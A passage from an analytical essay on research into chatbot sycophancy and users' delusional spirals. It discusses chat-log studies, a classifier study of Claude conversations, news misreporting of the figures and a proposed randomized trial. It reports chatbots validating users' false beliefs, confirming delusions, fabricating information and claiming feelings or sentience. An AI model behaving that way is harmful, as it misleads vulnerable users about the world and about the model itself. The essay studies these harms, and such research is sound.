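A model also cannot supply the rate that experiments miss. Estimating how many people spiral requires multiplying the simulation's result by the share of users who take agreement at face value and by the share of those who discuss one false theory for long enough. If these shares are 10% and 1%, and 31% of the users who meet both conditions spiral, a billion users would include 310,000 cases. If the shares are 1% and 0.1%, they would include 3,100. The simulation provides only the 31%, and nobody has measured the other two numbers.

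### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Chat logs record the long conversations that experiments lack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and had a Gemini model apply them. In a check of 560 of its decisions, the model matched the majority of human labellers 78% of the time. After correcting for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the humans.

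More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to the paper's introduction, and more than 70% according to a chart that gives every participant equal weight. Neither figure estimates π, because the researchers defined sycophancy broadly. One of their six labels for it covers messages that summarise what the user has said, which a good listener also does. Those messages made up 36% of the chatbots' total.

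The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often heavy use leads to delusion. People who still believe what the chatbot told them are also less likely to volunteer as victims. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the results may not hold for other models.

The study also has no comparison group. To find out whether sycophancy distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, researchers would need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If 80% of the chatbot messages in those logs were sycophantic too, sycophancy alone could not explain who spirals, whereas a figure of 20% would make it a much more plausible explanation.

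Even then, causation could run the other way. In these logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to become intimate. Similarly, a chatbot may agree more because its user is already deluded and insistent. The estimates of mutual influence by Mehta and colleagues are also correlational, so they can't establish the direction of causation.

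*DelusionEval* (2026) solves part of this problem. It tests how current chatbots respond to 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Every chatbot gets the same histories, so differences in behaviour must come from the chatbots, not the users. The chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of spirals. The method can't show how a user would have reacted to a different reply, so it can't show whether a better chatbot would have prevented the delusion.

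The logs are most useful to modellers for showing something the models leave out, which is claims about the chatbot itself. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. The models deal with claims about the outside world, such as whether vaccines are safe. A user has hardly any independent evidence about the chatbot itself, and a naive user is easiest to mislead when she has none.

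### Reality distortion in ordinary conversations

To find out how common such conversations are, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on who reports harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. This category covers conversations in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or provided fabricated information.

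The 0.076% figure is a share of conversations, not of people. If each user has 100 conversations a year, the affected users make up 0.076% of all users if all their conversations are of this kind, and 7.6% if each has only one. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data can't be used to narrow this range.

Classification errors also matter more when the outcome is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but an error of one level can mean that a moderate case is counted as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

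"Potential" means that the chatbot behaved in a way that could distort the user's beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as users who said Claude had opened their eyes and then acted on a conspiracy theory. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because many people would act later or never mention it. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation, so a count of complaints would miss them.

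The study gives some support to the mechanism in the simulations. In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, Claude could do so most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually escalated. But the researchers described these patterns only in conversations they had already flagged as distorting. Conversations in which validation didn't lead to distortion may be missing, which would make escalation look more typical than it is.

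In conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, a broader category that includes reality distortion, also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models might explain the rise, but so could changes in who gave ratings or in how openly people wrote about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

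### From the paper to the headline

People who repeat numbers like these can easily leave out the assumptions behind them. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that the measured rates would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues got that figure by multiplying Claude's rate by an assumed 100 million conversations a day, and they measured nothing on ChatGPT. But because The Decoder first mentioned that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, a reader could easily take the figure for an estimate about ChatGPT.

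The simulation is easy to misread in a similar way, because its title states that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". No people took part, but a journalist could read the title as a finding about people. The phrase "ideal Bayesians" also covers both the naive user and the informed one, who spirals far less often. The chat-log researchers describe the work more carefully, as a study of how "in simulation, sycophancy might lead to the formation of delusional beliefs".

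### How to weigh an idealised model

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could have happened and explaining how it did happen. The first, called a how-possibly explanation, is useful when people believe that the thing could not have happened, or could have happened in only one way. The simulation is a good how-possibly explanation. Its users are unrealistically ideal, so their false certainty can't come from forgetfulness or vanity. To explain how Brooks came to believe in his theory, we would also need evidence that he treated ChatGPT's replies as the simulated user does.

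Robustness analysis, which the biologist Richard Levins described in 1966, is one way to judge a model before collecting any data. The modeller changes the simplifying assumptions to see which conclusions depend on them. Chandra and colleagues varied the user's prior and the 99% threshold, but other assumptions matter more, including how much the user learns from other sources and whether she ever argues the other side.

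Agreement between models is useful evidence only if the models rest on different assumptions. Rabin and Schrag's model has a threshold that matches the one in Chandra and colleagues' model, but this adds little support because the two models are nearly the same. The critical level in Ghosh and colleagues' landscape model is better support because it comes from a different equation. But all three models assume that the user's current belief shapes the chatbot's next reply, so none of them can test that assumption.

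Robustness analysis shows how a model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit people. Testing that fit requires a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "Sycophancy can lead to spirals" is too weak, because no experiment could refute it. The models make sharper predictions about confidence. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and repeats it in every message, and the chatbot agrees each time without expressing a stronger opinion than hers.

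| Agreeing replies | Naive user | Informed user | User who averages opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 68% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 69% | 60% |

Researchers could test this safely with a trivial claim, such as the rule behind a number puzzle. Participants might give each reply less weight than simulated users do, so the shape of the confidence curve would be more informative than its height. On the log-odds scale, a naive user's confidence rises by the same amount with every reply, whereas an informed user's soon levels off.

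Such a test would show how most people respond to agreement, but not whether a few develop delusions. To study that, researchers would have to follow heavy chatbot users for weeks. AI companies are in the best position to do this, because they could randomly assign users to a more or less sycophantic version of the same chatbot. Existing models could serve as the two versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, although the two models also differ in other ways.

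The trial would have to measure users' beliefs, so it should count signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs rather than severe reality distortion potential. The latter is the wrong outcome because it includes the chatbot's own confirmation of delusions and would fall almost by definition if the chatbot flattered less. If a less sycophantic chatbot halved the share of conversations with signs of adopted distorted beliefs from 0.048% to 0.024%, a trial would need about 98,000 users in each group, with one conversation from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be far larger than any experiment so far, but Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million conversations from a single week. If the trial compared the current chatbot with a less sycophantic one, no participant would face more flattery than they already do.
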